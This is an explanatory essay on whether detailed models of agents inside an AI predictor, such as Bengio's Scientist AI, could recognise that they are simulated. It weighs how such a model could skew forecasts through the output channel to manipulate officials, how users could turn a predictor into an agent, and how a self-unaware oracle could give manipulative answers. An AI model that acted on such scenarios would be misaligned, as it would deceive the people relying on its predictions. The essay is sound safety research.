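# Does a more detailed model of an agent have more capacity to model its own situation?

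## Predictors that contain models of agents

A predictor is an AI system that answers questions by computing what is likely. For example, if someone asks whether a new drug will lower blood pressure, it returns a probability. To do this, it needs some representation of how the world works, which researchers call a world model. The world contains agents, which are things that act to reach goals, such as people, governments, companies and a growing number of machines. A good world model therefore has to predict what agents will do, and the part of it that predicts one agent is an agent model.

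Models of agents vary widely in detail. A coarse model specifies what the agent wants, a few of its beliefs, and how sensibly it pursues its goals. A detailed emulation reproduces the agent's reasoning step by step. If a predictor reproduces that reasoning closely enough, could the emulated agent work out that it is running inside a predictor and skew the prediction? If so, would using only coarse models remove the danger?

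Suppose a government has to choose between two plans, A and B, and a policy adviser named Ana will recommend one of them next week. Officials ask a predictor which plan she will recommend, and they read the forecast before they act. The predictor has Ana's old memos, the minutes of some meetings, cost estimates for both plans, and much general knowledge about how advisers behave.

The predictor could forecast Ana's recommendation without a model of her by counting past cases. If she recommended the cheaper plan in eight of ten, it could assign that plan a probability of 80%. This works until something changes. Suppose Ana's latest memo praises plan B, which the minister favors. She may mean it, or she may be being polite before recommending plan A. The memo's wording fits both readings, which lead to opposite forecasts, so the predictor needs hypotheses about what Ana wants and thinks.

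Much of the data a general predictor learns from is like that memo. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the research organization LawZero, points out that people write for purposes such as persuading or entertaining. A system that learns from raw text therefore learns the patterns by which people pursue goals through language, along with facts about the world. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* traces some of the unwanted drives of today's language models to their training to predict the next word of human writing, because some of the writers have goals. The goals themselves are never in the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) puts intentions, thoughts and beliefs among the things nobody can observe, so a predictor has to infer how probable they are.

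### The Scientist AI

The argument about modeled agents is easiest to state for the Scientist AI, a predictor that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worried that companies are building AI agents, and that both usual training methods, rewarding good results and imitating people, can give an agent goals that nobody chose, such as self-preservation. They divided agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another). The Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would do nothing except report probabilities.

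It has two parts. The world model generates theories, which are causal explanations in ordinary or formal language. The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer. For the officials, the question would describe the situation and Ana's record, and the candidate answer would be "Ana recommends plan A".

Usually many theories fit the data, and the design does not pick one. It gives each theory a weight, following Bayes' rule:

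weight of theory T ∝ prior of T × P(data | T)

The prior measures simplicity. It falls exponentially with the length of the theory, so that each extra bit it takes to write the theory down halves the prior. The other factor, the likelihood, is the probability of seeing the actual data if the theory were true. After scaling the weights so that they add up to one, the inference machine should return the weighted average of what the theories predict:

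P(answer | question) = Σ weight of T × P(answer | question, T)

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the forecast about Ana. Suppose she recommends the cheaper plan nine times in ten under the cost theory, and whichever plan the minister favors nine times in ten under the minister theory. Only three past cases distinguish the theories, because in all the others the minister favored the cheaper plan. In those three, Ana chose the cheaper plan twice and the minister's plan once. The probability of that record is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under the cost theory and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 under the minister theory, a ratio of nine to one. But if the cost theory takes two more bits to write down, its prior is a quarter of the other's, and the odds in its favor fall to nine to four. Plan A is now the cheaper one and the minister wants B, so the probability that Ana recommends A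 is (9 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 13, or about 65%.

A system that adopted only the leading theory would have answered 90%. The averaging is meant to prevent that kind of overconfidence. If two explanations fit the data equally well and an action is harmful under only one of them, Bengio and colleagues want the final estimate to reflect the possible harm.

No real system can list every theory and average over them all, so the 2025 proposal is to train the inference machine to approximate that average, largely on synthetic examples that the world model generates. When a theory takes a lot of computation to use, the inference machine approximates its predictions badly, tends to underestimate how well it fits the data, and so gives it less weight. The proposal's example is molecules. Quantum physics covers them in principle, but the calculations are infeasible for large systems, so cruder chemical theories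 get more weight, and for still larger systems biological concepts get more weight than chemical ones. The same should apply to models of Ana. A theory that followed her brain cell by cell might be true and still get less weight than "Ana likes cheap plans", because nobody can run it. Limited computing power therefore favors coarse agent models, except where they predict noticeably worse.

Bengio and colleagues think a system full of agent models need not become an agent itself, just as a scientist can study how liars behave without lying. They describe a machine with no built-in awareness of its situation and no memory that carries over from one query to the next. They also argue that the prior will disfavor theories with hidden agendas of their own. In the 2026 formal paper, they write that the ideal predictor may contain models of malicious agents "without being one", meaning that conditioning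 on data gives the predictor no objective concerning its own answers. That claim is about the predictor as a whole and leaves open what happens inside a model of one agent.

### The generator and the estimator

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads this line of work, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The version that LawZero describes in 2026 has a generator, which proposes hypotheses, explanations and arguments, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to them. Only the estimator has to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the generator will sometimes produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because the estimator evaluates them before they have any effect. They compare this to proof systems in which a weak but trustworthy verifier checks the work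 of a powerful, untrusted prover.

For Ana, the generator might propose "Ana expects plan B to run over budget" or "Ana wants a promotion and the minister likes B", and the estimator would say how probable each statement is and how probable plan A is given each. Part of the agent model is then written in readable sentences, but some of it may not be. The 2026 formal paper describes a similar pair of components, the Explainer and the Predictor (where "Predictor" means only the part that estimates probabilities, not the whole system), and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs that never appear as statements. Simple sentences about Ana therefore do not guarantee that the computation behind the probability is equally simple.

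LawZero also changes the training data. In a step it calls contextualization, "plan B is better value" would become "Ana wrote on March 3 that plan B is better value", which is true even if Ana was wrong or insincere. The system would then have to infer hidden variables, including whether plan B is better value and what else led Ana to write the memo. LawZero wants the system to treat a person's stated goal as evidence to be explained, whereas a language model might imitate the goal. Bengio and colleagues expect facts about the world to be central to these explanations, because people's beliefs generally depend on how things are. Still, if most documents in the dataset are presented as something a person did, the predictor has many occasions to model the people behind them.

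A further requirement, consequence invariance, is that training must never reward or penalize the estimator for the effects of its answers. If a forecast of plan A pleases the officials or leads to a better policy, that effect must not feed back into the training run that produced the forecast.

The forecast still has effects. Officials who read "65% for A" may start preparing for A, Ana may hear of it, and A becomes easier to recommend. Researchers call this performative prediction. Suppose the chance of A is 65% when the published forecast is 50%, and rises by three points for every ten points added to the forecast. Publishing 65% then raises the chance to 69.5%, and the forecast would have to be about 71% to remain accurate after officials read it. In LawZero's approach, the estimator answers hypothetical questions of the form "if the published answer were *q*, how probable would A be?",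 for various values of *q*. Separate code, called the scaffold, decides what to release and can withhold an answer when the estimated risk of harm is too high. Sometimes several forecasts would each be accurate if published, and the scaffold then has to choose among them by explicit rules that outsiders can audit.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that a predictor gets the same result whether it treats its published answer as evidence or as something set from outside, unless it models the process that generates its own reports. A predictor can therefore account for its forecast's effects on Ana while representing very little about itself. Its world model needs to include the published number, but perhaps not much about where the number came from.

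### The question

The real Ana may know that officials consult a predictor, and if she does, a decent model of her should include that belief. The dispute is over whether the modeled Ana could also have three abilities that go beyond holding that belief.

One requirement is that the agent model represent the surrounding predictor that is computing this forecast. The representation would need enough detail to reason about how the predictor works, for example that it averages over theories or that officials see a single number at the end. A general belief that officials like forecasts would not be enough.

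Noticing that one is a simulation is a separate ability. The real Ana could know everything about the predictor and still correctly believe that she is sitting at a desk in a ministry. To notice that she is a simulation, the modeled Ana would have to conclude that a predictor is computing her. Philosophers call this a self-locating belief because it concerns one's place in the world.

A modeled agent can also influence the predictor's output. Every agent model does this trivially, since predicting A for Ana raises the forecast for A. It is disputed whether a modeled agent can choose between A and B based on the effects the forecast will have. The output channel is the route from the modeled behavior to the predictor's answer and its readers. A modeled Ana who used it might pick B to scare the officials away from A. The forecast would then be wrong about the real Ana and would also influence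 the government.

On one view, a coarse model of an agent can't model its own situation because it contains no reasoning process. "Ana prefers cheap plans and acts on that nine times in ten" gives only a preference and an error rate. It has no way to take in evidence or draw conclusions, so no thought about the predictor can occur in it. A detailed emulation does contain a reasoning process, and it might work out about its own situation whatever the real Ana could work out about hers. People who hold this view will look for trouble in detailed models and regard coarse ones as safer.

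On the opposing view, the main danger is the predictor's search for plans, not the agent model's self-awareness. To predict what a competent agent would do about a goal, the predictor has to search for good ways of reaching it. This ascribed optimization can turn up a harmful plan even if the agent model is two lines long and represents nothing about itself. Bengio and colleagues raise a version of this worry in the 2025 proposal, warning that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers. LawZero's later overview proposes keeping questions about agents' behavior out of a public interface. Someone who holds this view can accept the other side's claims about the machinery coarse models lack and still deny that such models are safe.

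## What level of detail means in a model of an agent

A predictor could forecast Ana's recommendation by counting her past memos, by simulating every neuron in her head, or by something in between. The table lists five kinds of model, starting with the one that includes the least detail about Ana's inner workings.

| Model of Ana | What it stores | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral statistics | Counts of what she recommended in which circumstances | A frequency |
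| Goal plus rationality | What she wants and how reliably she pursues it | How well each plan serves the goal, and from that a probability for each plan |
| Beliefs, desires and planning | The same, plus what she believes and what information reaches her | How her beliefs change, and which plan then looks best to her |
| Simulation of her thinking | Her memories, habits of attention and rules of thumb | Each thought in turn, until a recommendation comes out |
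| Brain emulation | Her neurons, their connections and their current state | The physical changes in her brain from moment to moment |

A model of an agent, say Ana, is coarse if it is built from her goals, beliefs and desires. Statistics about her behavior are even coarser, because they include none of these. A simulation of her thinking or her brain is a detailed emulation.

### Goals and the exp(βQ) formula

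If the ministry adds a plan C, there are no past cases of C to count. The predictor can still use the goal of saving money, because it can work out from C's price what someone with that goal would think of the plan.

People don't always pick the best option, though, so the model also needs a rule for mistakes. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, named after a distribution in statistical physics:

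P(a) ∝ exp(β Q(a))

Here *a* is an action, Q(a) measures how well it serves the agent's goal (counting later consequences), and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions over worse ones. Dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them gives probabilities.

Suppose Ana wants to save money, so that Q(A) = 1 and Q(B) = 0, and suppose β = 2. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, so the probability that she recommends plan A is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. With β = 0, she recommends each plan with probability 0.5. With β = 5, she recommends A more than 99% of the time, and as β grows without limit, that probability approaches 1. Only the difference between the Q values matters, so with β = 2, adding ten to both leaves the probability at 0.88.

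Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this exponential formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward) and derives it from axioms. One axiom requires the ratio between the probabilities of two actions to depend only on the difference between their Q values, regardless of which other actions are available. With three plans, the probability ratio of A to C must equal the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C. The function therefore has to turn sums of differences into products of ratios. If better actions must also get higher probabilities, only an exponential with positive β satisfies these requirements.

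The formula also goes wrong because of the axiom about the menu. Suppose we split plan A into two versions that differ only in the color of the folder, each with Q = 1. The formula then gives each version 47% and lowers plan B from 12% to 6%. But offering A in two folders doesn't make Ana less likely to recommend B. Pitis accepts that the axiom fails for similar or correlated actions, and offers it as a principle for designing agents, without claiming that people obey it.

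*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that human errors are often systematic. People react to how a choice is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and settle for an option that is good enough. A single noise parameter doesn't capture any of these patterns. It doesn't capture improvement either. With fixed Q values and β = 2, Ana would make the same proportion of mistakes after twenty years in the job. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning, so its model of a learner adds an estimate of the rewards that improves over time.

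### Working backwards to a goal

The predictor can't observe Ana's goal, so it must infer it from what she does. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that people do this by running a model of planning in reverse. The observer estimates how probable the observed actions would be under each of several possible goals, then applies Bayes' rule to work out how probable each goal is.

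Suppose Ana wants either to save money, which favors plan A, or to please the minister, which favors plan B, and the two goals are equally likely at the start. Under either goal, the favored plan has Q = 1, the other has Q = 0, and β = 2. By the formula, one recommendation of A multiplies the odds of the money goal by 7.39, raising its probability to 0.88. The predictor then averages over both goals to forecast her next recommendation, which gives plan A a probability of 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 79%.

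Baker and colleagues tested the idea on 16 people, who watched small circles move through mazes and rated which of three marked goals each circle was heading for. They compared three versions of the model, along with a simple heuristic based only on the latest movement. In one version, the agent has a fixed goal, so only noise can explain a detour. In another, the goal can change along the way, and in the third, the agent can have subgoals, such as an errand before the final destination. In the first experiment, the version with changing goals matched people's ratings best.

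The paper's example is a woman who stops in the street and runs back the way she came. A model that assumes a fixed goal has to treat her as erratic by giving her a low β. A model that allows goals to change can represent her as having changed her mind. A slightly more detailed model therefore explains some of the behavior that looks irrational in a very coarse one.

### Beliefs, desires and planning

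The circles in those mazes always knew where everything was, but real people often don't, and a model that leaves this out will be wrong about them. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hungry student who leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck parked on the far side, turns back, and buys Korean food. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. That truck was never there, so a model that includes only the objects in the scene as possible goals can't infer that he wanted it.

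Their model has three parts. Perception determines what the student can see from where he stands. Inference updates his beliefs on what he sees, using Bayes' rule. Planning then chooses efficient actions given his beliefs and desires, with the exp(βQ) formula to allow for mistakes. The observer runs all this backwards:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

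Suppose plan B used to be cheaper, and an email to Ana on Monday announced that plan A now is. A model that includes only her goal assumes that she knows the current prices, and gives an 88% chance that she chooses A. A model that also includes her beliefs can allow for a 20% chance that she missed the email and still thinks B is cheaper. The forecast becomes 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or about 73%.

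Across 73 food-truck scenarios, the full model's estimates correlated with people's judgments at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version whose agent always knew the truth scored 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. A set of statistical cues about the student's movements scored surprisingly well on beliefs, at 0.77, but had the lowest score on desires, at 0.62. Baker and colleagues had to fit ten weights for those cues, then 48 new ones for a second experiment. In that experiment, people inferred the hidden locations of three food carts from the path of someone searching for them, and the cues scored 0.61, against 0.91 for the full model. So behavioral statistics can rival a model of beliefs in a narrow setting, but they need new weights when the setting changes.

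These figures measure how closely a model agrees with people who watched a triangle on a screen, so they don't show how well the model would predict an actual student, let alone a policy adviser.

The student's mental life is also very limited. He considers only three possibilities for the far parking spot: it holds the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. He revises his beliefs rationally as evidence comes in, but he can't come up with a fourth possibility. Unlike the observer, who has a model of him, the student has no model of anyone.

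### The intentional stance

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum presented inverse planning as a formal version of an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one works out its physical makeup and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will do what its designers built it to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

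To take the intentional stance, one first attributes to the agent the beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world. These are mostly the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. False beliefs need a specific explanation, such as the missed email. One then attributes the desires it ought to have, starting with basic ones like survival and comfort, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett starts by assuming ideal rationality and revises downward as circumstances require. The parameter β is a crude way to do that with one number. To attribute true beliefs to Ana, the predictor has to know the relevant truths itself, so a coarse model of her depends partly on the predictor's own knowledge.

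The intentional stance can be applied to anything, which is an obvious worry about it. One could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that this adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew the lectern would stay put. With people, the stance is often the only practical way to get a prediction. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the stance, but its success at prediction is an objective matter.

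His thermostat is a harder case. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so it is too generous to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too hot or too cold, or that the boiler is on or off. We can only attribute to it something like "the A is too F, so do K". The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment.

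Dennett then gives the thermostat an eye that can spot shivering people and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. He adds some geography, so that if it learns it's in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it's probably somewhere cold. He also gives it more to do, such as buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without internal changes. Eventually only one interpretation of its internal states works in practice, though others remain possible in principle, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Representation doesn't begin at any single point along the way.

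The two-line model of Ana has the values Q(A) = 1, Q(B) = 0 and β = 2. These numbers could equally well describe a driver choosing between two roads. The predictor, not the model, supplies the interpretation that they concern budgets and ministries. An emulation of Ana with thousands of connected beliefs about her colleagues, her office and last year's overspending would be much harder to relabel as a driver.

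The numbers don't even determine what she wants. If she had the opposite preferences and reliably tried to frustrate them, Q and β would both change sign, βQ would stay the same, and she would make the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty, because behavior alone can't rule out that people are *anti*-rational, and a preference for simpler models doesn't fix it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on an observer's prior choices, including where to draw its boundary and what to count as a meaningful goal. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees" perfectly. They mention predictive power as one possible way to choose between such descriptions, which would be close to Dennett's answer about the lectern.

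### From the thinking process to the brain

A successful belief-and-desire model does not by itself show that the agent's head contains matching parts. Dennett thinks many people confuse two claims. The first, which he regards as beyond doubt, is that human behavior has a pattern we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. The second is that a similar pattern inside the brain produces the one in behavior, and he finds some version of this likely but far from certain. The predictor could therefore have a very good coarse model of Ana and know almost nothing about how she thinks.

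A simulation of an agent's thinking has to get the steps right. Cognitive scientists often use David Marr's levels to separate the problem a system solves (the computational level) from the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level) and the hardware that carries it out. In the food-truck paper, Baker and colleagues place their model on the computational level and say that people might reach the same inferences by a different procedure that requires less computation.

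Many models fall between a bare goal and a full simulation. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) splits a person's behavior into choosing an outline of a plan and carrying it out, with a separate β for each. With such a model, the predictor could distinguish between Ana picking a poor line of argument and Ana picking a good one but misreading a table. Or it could model her as someone who goes through the cost estimates in order and recommends the first plan within budget. This model is hardly longer than the exp(βQ) formula, but it has steps, and it makes a new kind of prediction, that shuffling the pages could change her recommendation. Adding her memory of last year, her wandering attention and the conversation with the minister that she rehearses in her head would bring the model closer to a detailed emulation, though there is no sharp line where it becomes one.

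A brain emulation tracks neurons instead of thoughts. Nothing in it is labeled "wants to save money", and the predictor could run it without attributing any goal to Ana. The predictor would let the simulated brain run and read the memo.

Dennett imagines Martians who predict at an even lower level. They are such good physicists that they can predict the stock market particle by particle, including a broker's exact finger movements as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But if they did only that, they would miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Dennett then has a Martian compete with an ordinary human. Both overhear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone, telling someone to pick up wine and drive carefully because the boss is coming to dinner. The human predicts at once that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same forecast only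 after calculating, among much else, how the car brakes at an intersection five miles away. The extra detail doesn't improve the forecast about dinner, though it would matter for predicting the broker's finger movements.

### Five things that "detail" can mean

The level of detail in a model of an agent may refer to several different properties. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, names three ways a simulation can vary. Fidelity is something like its resolution. Fragmentation means simulating only some components of the whole, as a programmer might run a few functions from a large program. Time-to-live is how long the simulated thing exists in real time outside the simulation. When you wonder whether a friend will like a birthday present, you run a short, low-fidelity, highly fragmented simulation of the friend,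 which Marks considers safe.

For the question about Ana, it helps to separate five properties, some of which overlap with those three.

- **Fidelity to the process.** A chess program can predict many of a grandmaster's moves by searching through millions of positions, which no grandmaster does. Its forecasts may be excellent while its steps have little in common with the player's.
- **Range of beliefs.** A faithful simulation of Ana adding up a column of figures might contain nothing except numbers. A coarse model could list ten thousand of her beliefs about politics without reproducing one step of her thinking.
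- **Amount of computation.** The formula for a fallible agent looks simple, but somebody has to calculate the Q values. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a study of simulated investors, models a fallible human trader by first working out the values for a fully rational one and then adding errors with β = 0.2. The model of the mediocre trader therefore needs all the computation of the ideal one. For Ana, "Q(A) = 1" may conceal a long analysis of cost overruns.
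- **Length of description.** This is the number of bits it takes to write the model down.
- **Running time.** A model may cover two seconds of Ana's thinking or a month of it. Since a fast computer could fit the month into a second, time-to-live as Marks defines it doesn't tell us how much thinking the simulated Ana gets done.

A model can be detailed in most of these senses and still cover only fragments of the agent. The predictor might simulate Ana's reading of the cost table very faithfully but leave out her childhood, her commute and her beliefs about predictors. That simulation is detailed, but we can infer little from this about what the simulated Ana could work out.

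Dennett (1991) carefully examines the tradeoff between length and accuracy in *Real Patterns*. He considers pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Sending such a picture dot by dot always takes 900 bits. If it shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Saying "bars, with so much noise", without listing the exceptions, takes fewer still. The exp(βQ) model of Ana is of this last kind, since it describes her as recommending the cheap plan, with 12% noise.

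In Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns", Jones and Brown bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found regularities in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors, but each prediction takes more work. Both patterns are real, and both men can get rich. A predictor faces the same choice for every agent it models, and the best level of detail depends on how much the errors matter.

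### Short rules and enormous computations

A model with a short description can still involve a complex computation. An example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off, and time moves in steps. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbors are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next step. Otherwise it is off.

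That is the entire physics of this world, yet some patterns persist and move. A "glider" of five cells travels diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy it in four steps and then repair itself. In principle, one can build a universal Turing machine, a device that can run any computer program, out of such parts. Dennett cites the writer William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a machine would take up about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimeter wide, the screen would be about three kilometers across, and the pattern would look like a hazy glow from far enough away to see all of it.

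Since the machine can run any program, it can play chess. Someone who knew it was playing chess could predict its next move from the intentional stance, by asking what a good player would do. The alternative, according to Dennett, is to apply the rule about neighboring cells to a few trillion cells for a few hundred thousand steps. Both methods predict the same object, but only the first treats it as a chess player with a goal.

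To produce a chess player, the rule also needs a starting arrangement, which takes bits to describe. But the arrangement consists largely of repeated parts, so its description can be far shorter than a list of 10¹³ cells, and the history that unfolds from it is many orders of magnitude longer than that list. It is just as easy to construct a model that has a very long description but takes little computation to use, such as a table of Ana's answers to a million questions, which needs only a single lookup.

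The Scientist AI's penalty on long theories is therefore large for the million-answer table and small for a short rule that generates a vast computation, such as a theory of a simple universe in which agents eventually arise. The short rule's disadvantage is the amount of computation it takes to run. Limiting the length of a predictor's agent models won't keep detailed emulations out of it.

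## What a modeled agent needs to represent its own situation

Suppose the predictor forecasts that Ana will recommend plan B, and it does so because the Ana in its model thinks she is inside a predictor and prefers B for that reason. Four things have to be in place for this to happen:

- The model includes a world in which predictors exist.
- It includes a self-locating belief, the belief that a predictor is computing her.
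- Some prior or evidence makes that belief probable enough to matter.
- Her choice between A and B depends on the belief.

Writers often use one phrase, such as "situational awareness", for all of these things, but a model can have some of them without the others.

The two-line model of Ana, with Q(A) = 1, Q(B) = 0 and β = 2, contains no beliefs, so it has none about predictors. The model that allows for a missed email comes closer because it already has a variable for her belief about prices, and the predictor can add another for "officials consult a predictor before they read my memo". If the real Ana holds that belief, an emulation of her thinking would contain it too, along with whatever else she has read about such systems.

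Almost any model more detailed than the bare formula can therefore easily include a world with predictors in it. But that alone might only lead her to write a more careful memo.

### Beliefs about one's own place

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) begins with the standard example of a self-locating belief, which comes from the philosopher John Perry. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess." A belief with a name or description in place of "I" doesn't explain what he did, because everyone else in the store could have believed that John Perry was making a mess without touching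 their own carts.

David Lewis, another philosopher, imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If that is possible, someone can have a complete description of the world and still not know who they are in it. Similarly, a model of Ana could accurately describe the ministry and the predictor, and include the fact that one Ana is at a desk and another is in a computation, without specifying which one she takes herself to be.

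Beliefs of this kind matter because they change what people do. In another of Perry's examples, a bear attacks one of two hikers. Both believe that the bear is attacking John, but John curls up into a ball while his companion runs for help.

Some philosophers deny that such beliefs are special. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* discusses a book that argues this, Cappelen and Dever's *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). That dispute is about the theory of belief and matters little here. Either way, something in the model has to distinguish "I am at the desk" from "I am in the computation" before Ana can act on the difference.

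In *Embedded Agency*, a survey about agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe one form it could take. Such an agent might store what it knows about itself from introspection separately from its hypotheses about the universe, and use a "bridging hypothesis" to connect the two. Ana would know from introspection that "I am comparing two plans". Her picture of the world would include an adviser comparing two plans and a predictor computing that comparison. The bridging hypothesis would identify the comparison she is aware of with either the adviser's or the predictor's. Demski and Garrabrant aren't sure this is the right structure, and remark that babies don't seem to learn this way.

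### The oracle in Mexico

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposes a safety measure based on the gap between knowing about the world and locating oneself in it. Byrnes suggested building an oracle (an AI system that only answers questions) whose world model has no concept of "me".

Suppose this oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and learns from news stories, some of which report that an AI project is using that supercomputer. Its world model will then include the project, but not the belief "I am that project", because there is no "me" to which the description could apply. Byrnes compares this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". He thinks that nobody can derive a first-person perspective from any amount of third-person information either. He concluded that a system that doesn't know it is a physical computation could not engage in self-preservation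 or manipulation.

Such an oracle can still end up reasoning about itself. Byrnes imagines asking it for the least improbable scenario in which someone finds a cure for cancer within ten years. The cure works, and newspapers write about the oracle. When someone then asks for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the answer might begin with scientists in Mexico consulting the famous oracle. To complete that scenario, the system has to predict what the oracle would tell them, perhaps after reading its own source code, just as it would predict the output of any other machine. If it wrongly expected the oracle to be manipulative, its own answer could be manipulative too. Byrnes considers this a bizarrely specific mistake, but as a precaution he would ask only about cures discovered by people with no access to AI oracles.

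This case is useful for thinking about Ana because a model of the predictor affects the predictor's answer, though nothing has the belief "that's me". *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) describes a similar possibility, in which an oracle predicts a world where some oracle is in use without realizing that it is that oracle, and so ignores the connection between its own prediction and the published one. A predictor with this flaw could work out how the officials will react to "the forecast" while treating the forecast as unrelated to the number it is about to return.

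Readers of Byrnes's post doubted that anyone could build a self-unaware system. One commenter pointed out that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it. Byrnes had given a future language model and a brain-like algorithm as examples of self-unaware systems, but the commenter thought both could well turn out to be self-aware, and that the second sounded like a description of humans. The commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware.

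Byrnes withdrew two of his examples of self-unaware systems. The first was any system that takes inputs, performs a deterministic computation and returns an output, which he later marked as wrong. As a commenter noted, an ordinary agent trained by reward can be a deterministic program. The second was a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction, an idealized procedure that searches all computable theories and favors short ones. Byrnes had written that its world model would never contain the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction". He corrected this, writing that the hypercomputer selects a predictive algorithm and that it isn't obvious whether that algorithm is self-unaware.

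A predictor may have no "me" in its overall design and still contain a modeled agent that has one. Any decent model of Ana needs a "me", since the real Ana has one.

About two weeks after the original post, Byrnes called the self-unaware design "entirely unnecessary" in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (August 2019). He now thought that cutting off a system's information about itself might make its world model worse, because knowing how one came to believe something is useful. He still expected oracles of this general type to be safe if people followed certain rules, such as fixing the training data in advance, though he has since lost his enthusiasm for that approach as well.

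### How probable the belief is

Ana could fully understand what it would mean for a predictor to be computing her, yet give that possibility a probability of one in a billion. Most people treat the idea that they live in a simulation roughly this way. For the possibility to affect her choice, she needs a reason to take it seriously.

One possible reason is a counting argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if there will be many more simulated human lives than real ones, we should expect to be living in a simulation ourselves. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) writes the simplest version as a ratio, where S is the set of simulated people and R the set of real ones:

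P(simulated) = |S| / (|S| + |R|)

If there is one real Ana and the predictor runs its model of her once, then by this argument her probability of being a simulation is 1/2. With nine runs, it is 9/10. So if Ana accepted the argument and knew how often officials ask about her, she might assign a high probability to being a simulation without having seen anything strange.

It is hard to decide which models count as simulated agents. If the two-line formula counts as a simulated Ana, then anyone whose behavior has been forecast in a spreadsheet should suspect that they are a simulation in that spreadsheet, which seems absurd. If only detailed emulations count, coarse models add nothing to the ratio, no matter how many the predictor runs. The 2014 work describes the ratio as naive and replaces it with a calculation based on algorithmic probability.

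A coarse model of Ana wouldn't do this counting, so the predictor would have to enter a probability for her, ideally the one the real Ana acts on. An emulation could work through the argument, and might also find evidence about its situation, such as a room with missing details.

### Does the belief need memory?

Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 proposal that situational awareness depends on a persistent state, along with senses to observe one's place in the world and enough short-term memory to reason about it all. The persistent state keeps the agent directed at its goals. It stores those goals, the attributes that define the agent, and the agent's situation, and it changes as new observations arrive. The Scientist AI they propose has no such state, since each query goes to a "fresh instance".

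A person can locate himself with little memory, though. Another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, has amnesia and is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed description of the library, and still doesn't know who or where he is. But he could at least learn where he is from a sign reading "aisle five, floor six", even if he didn't remember how he got there.

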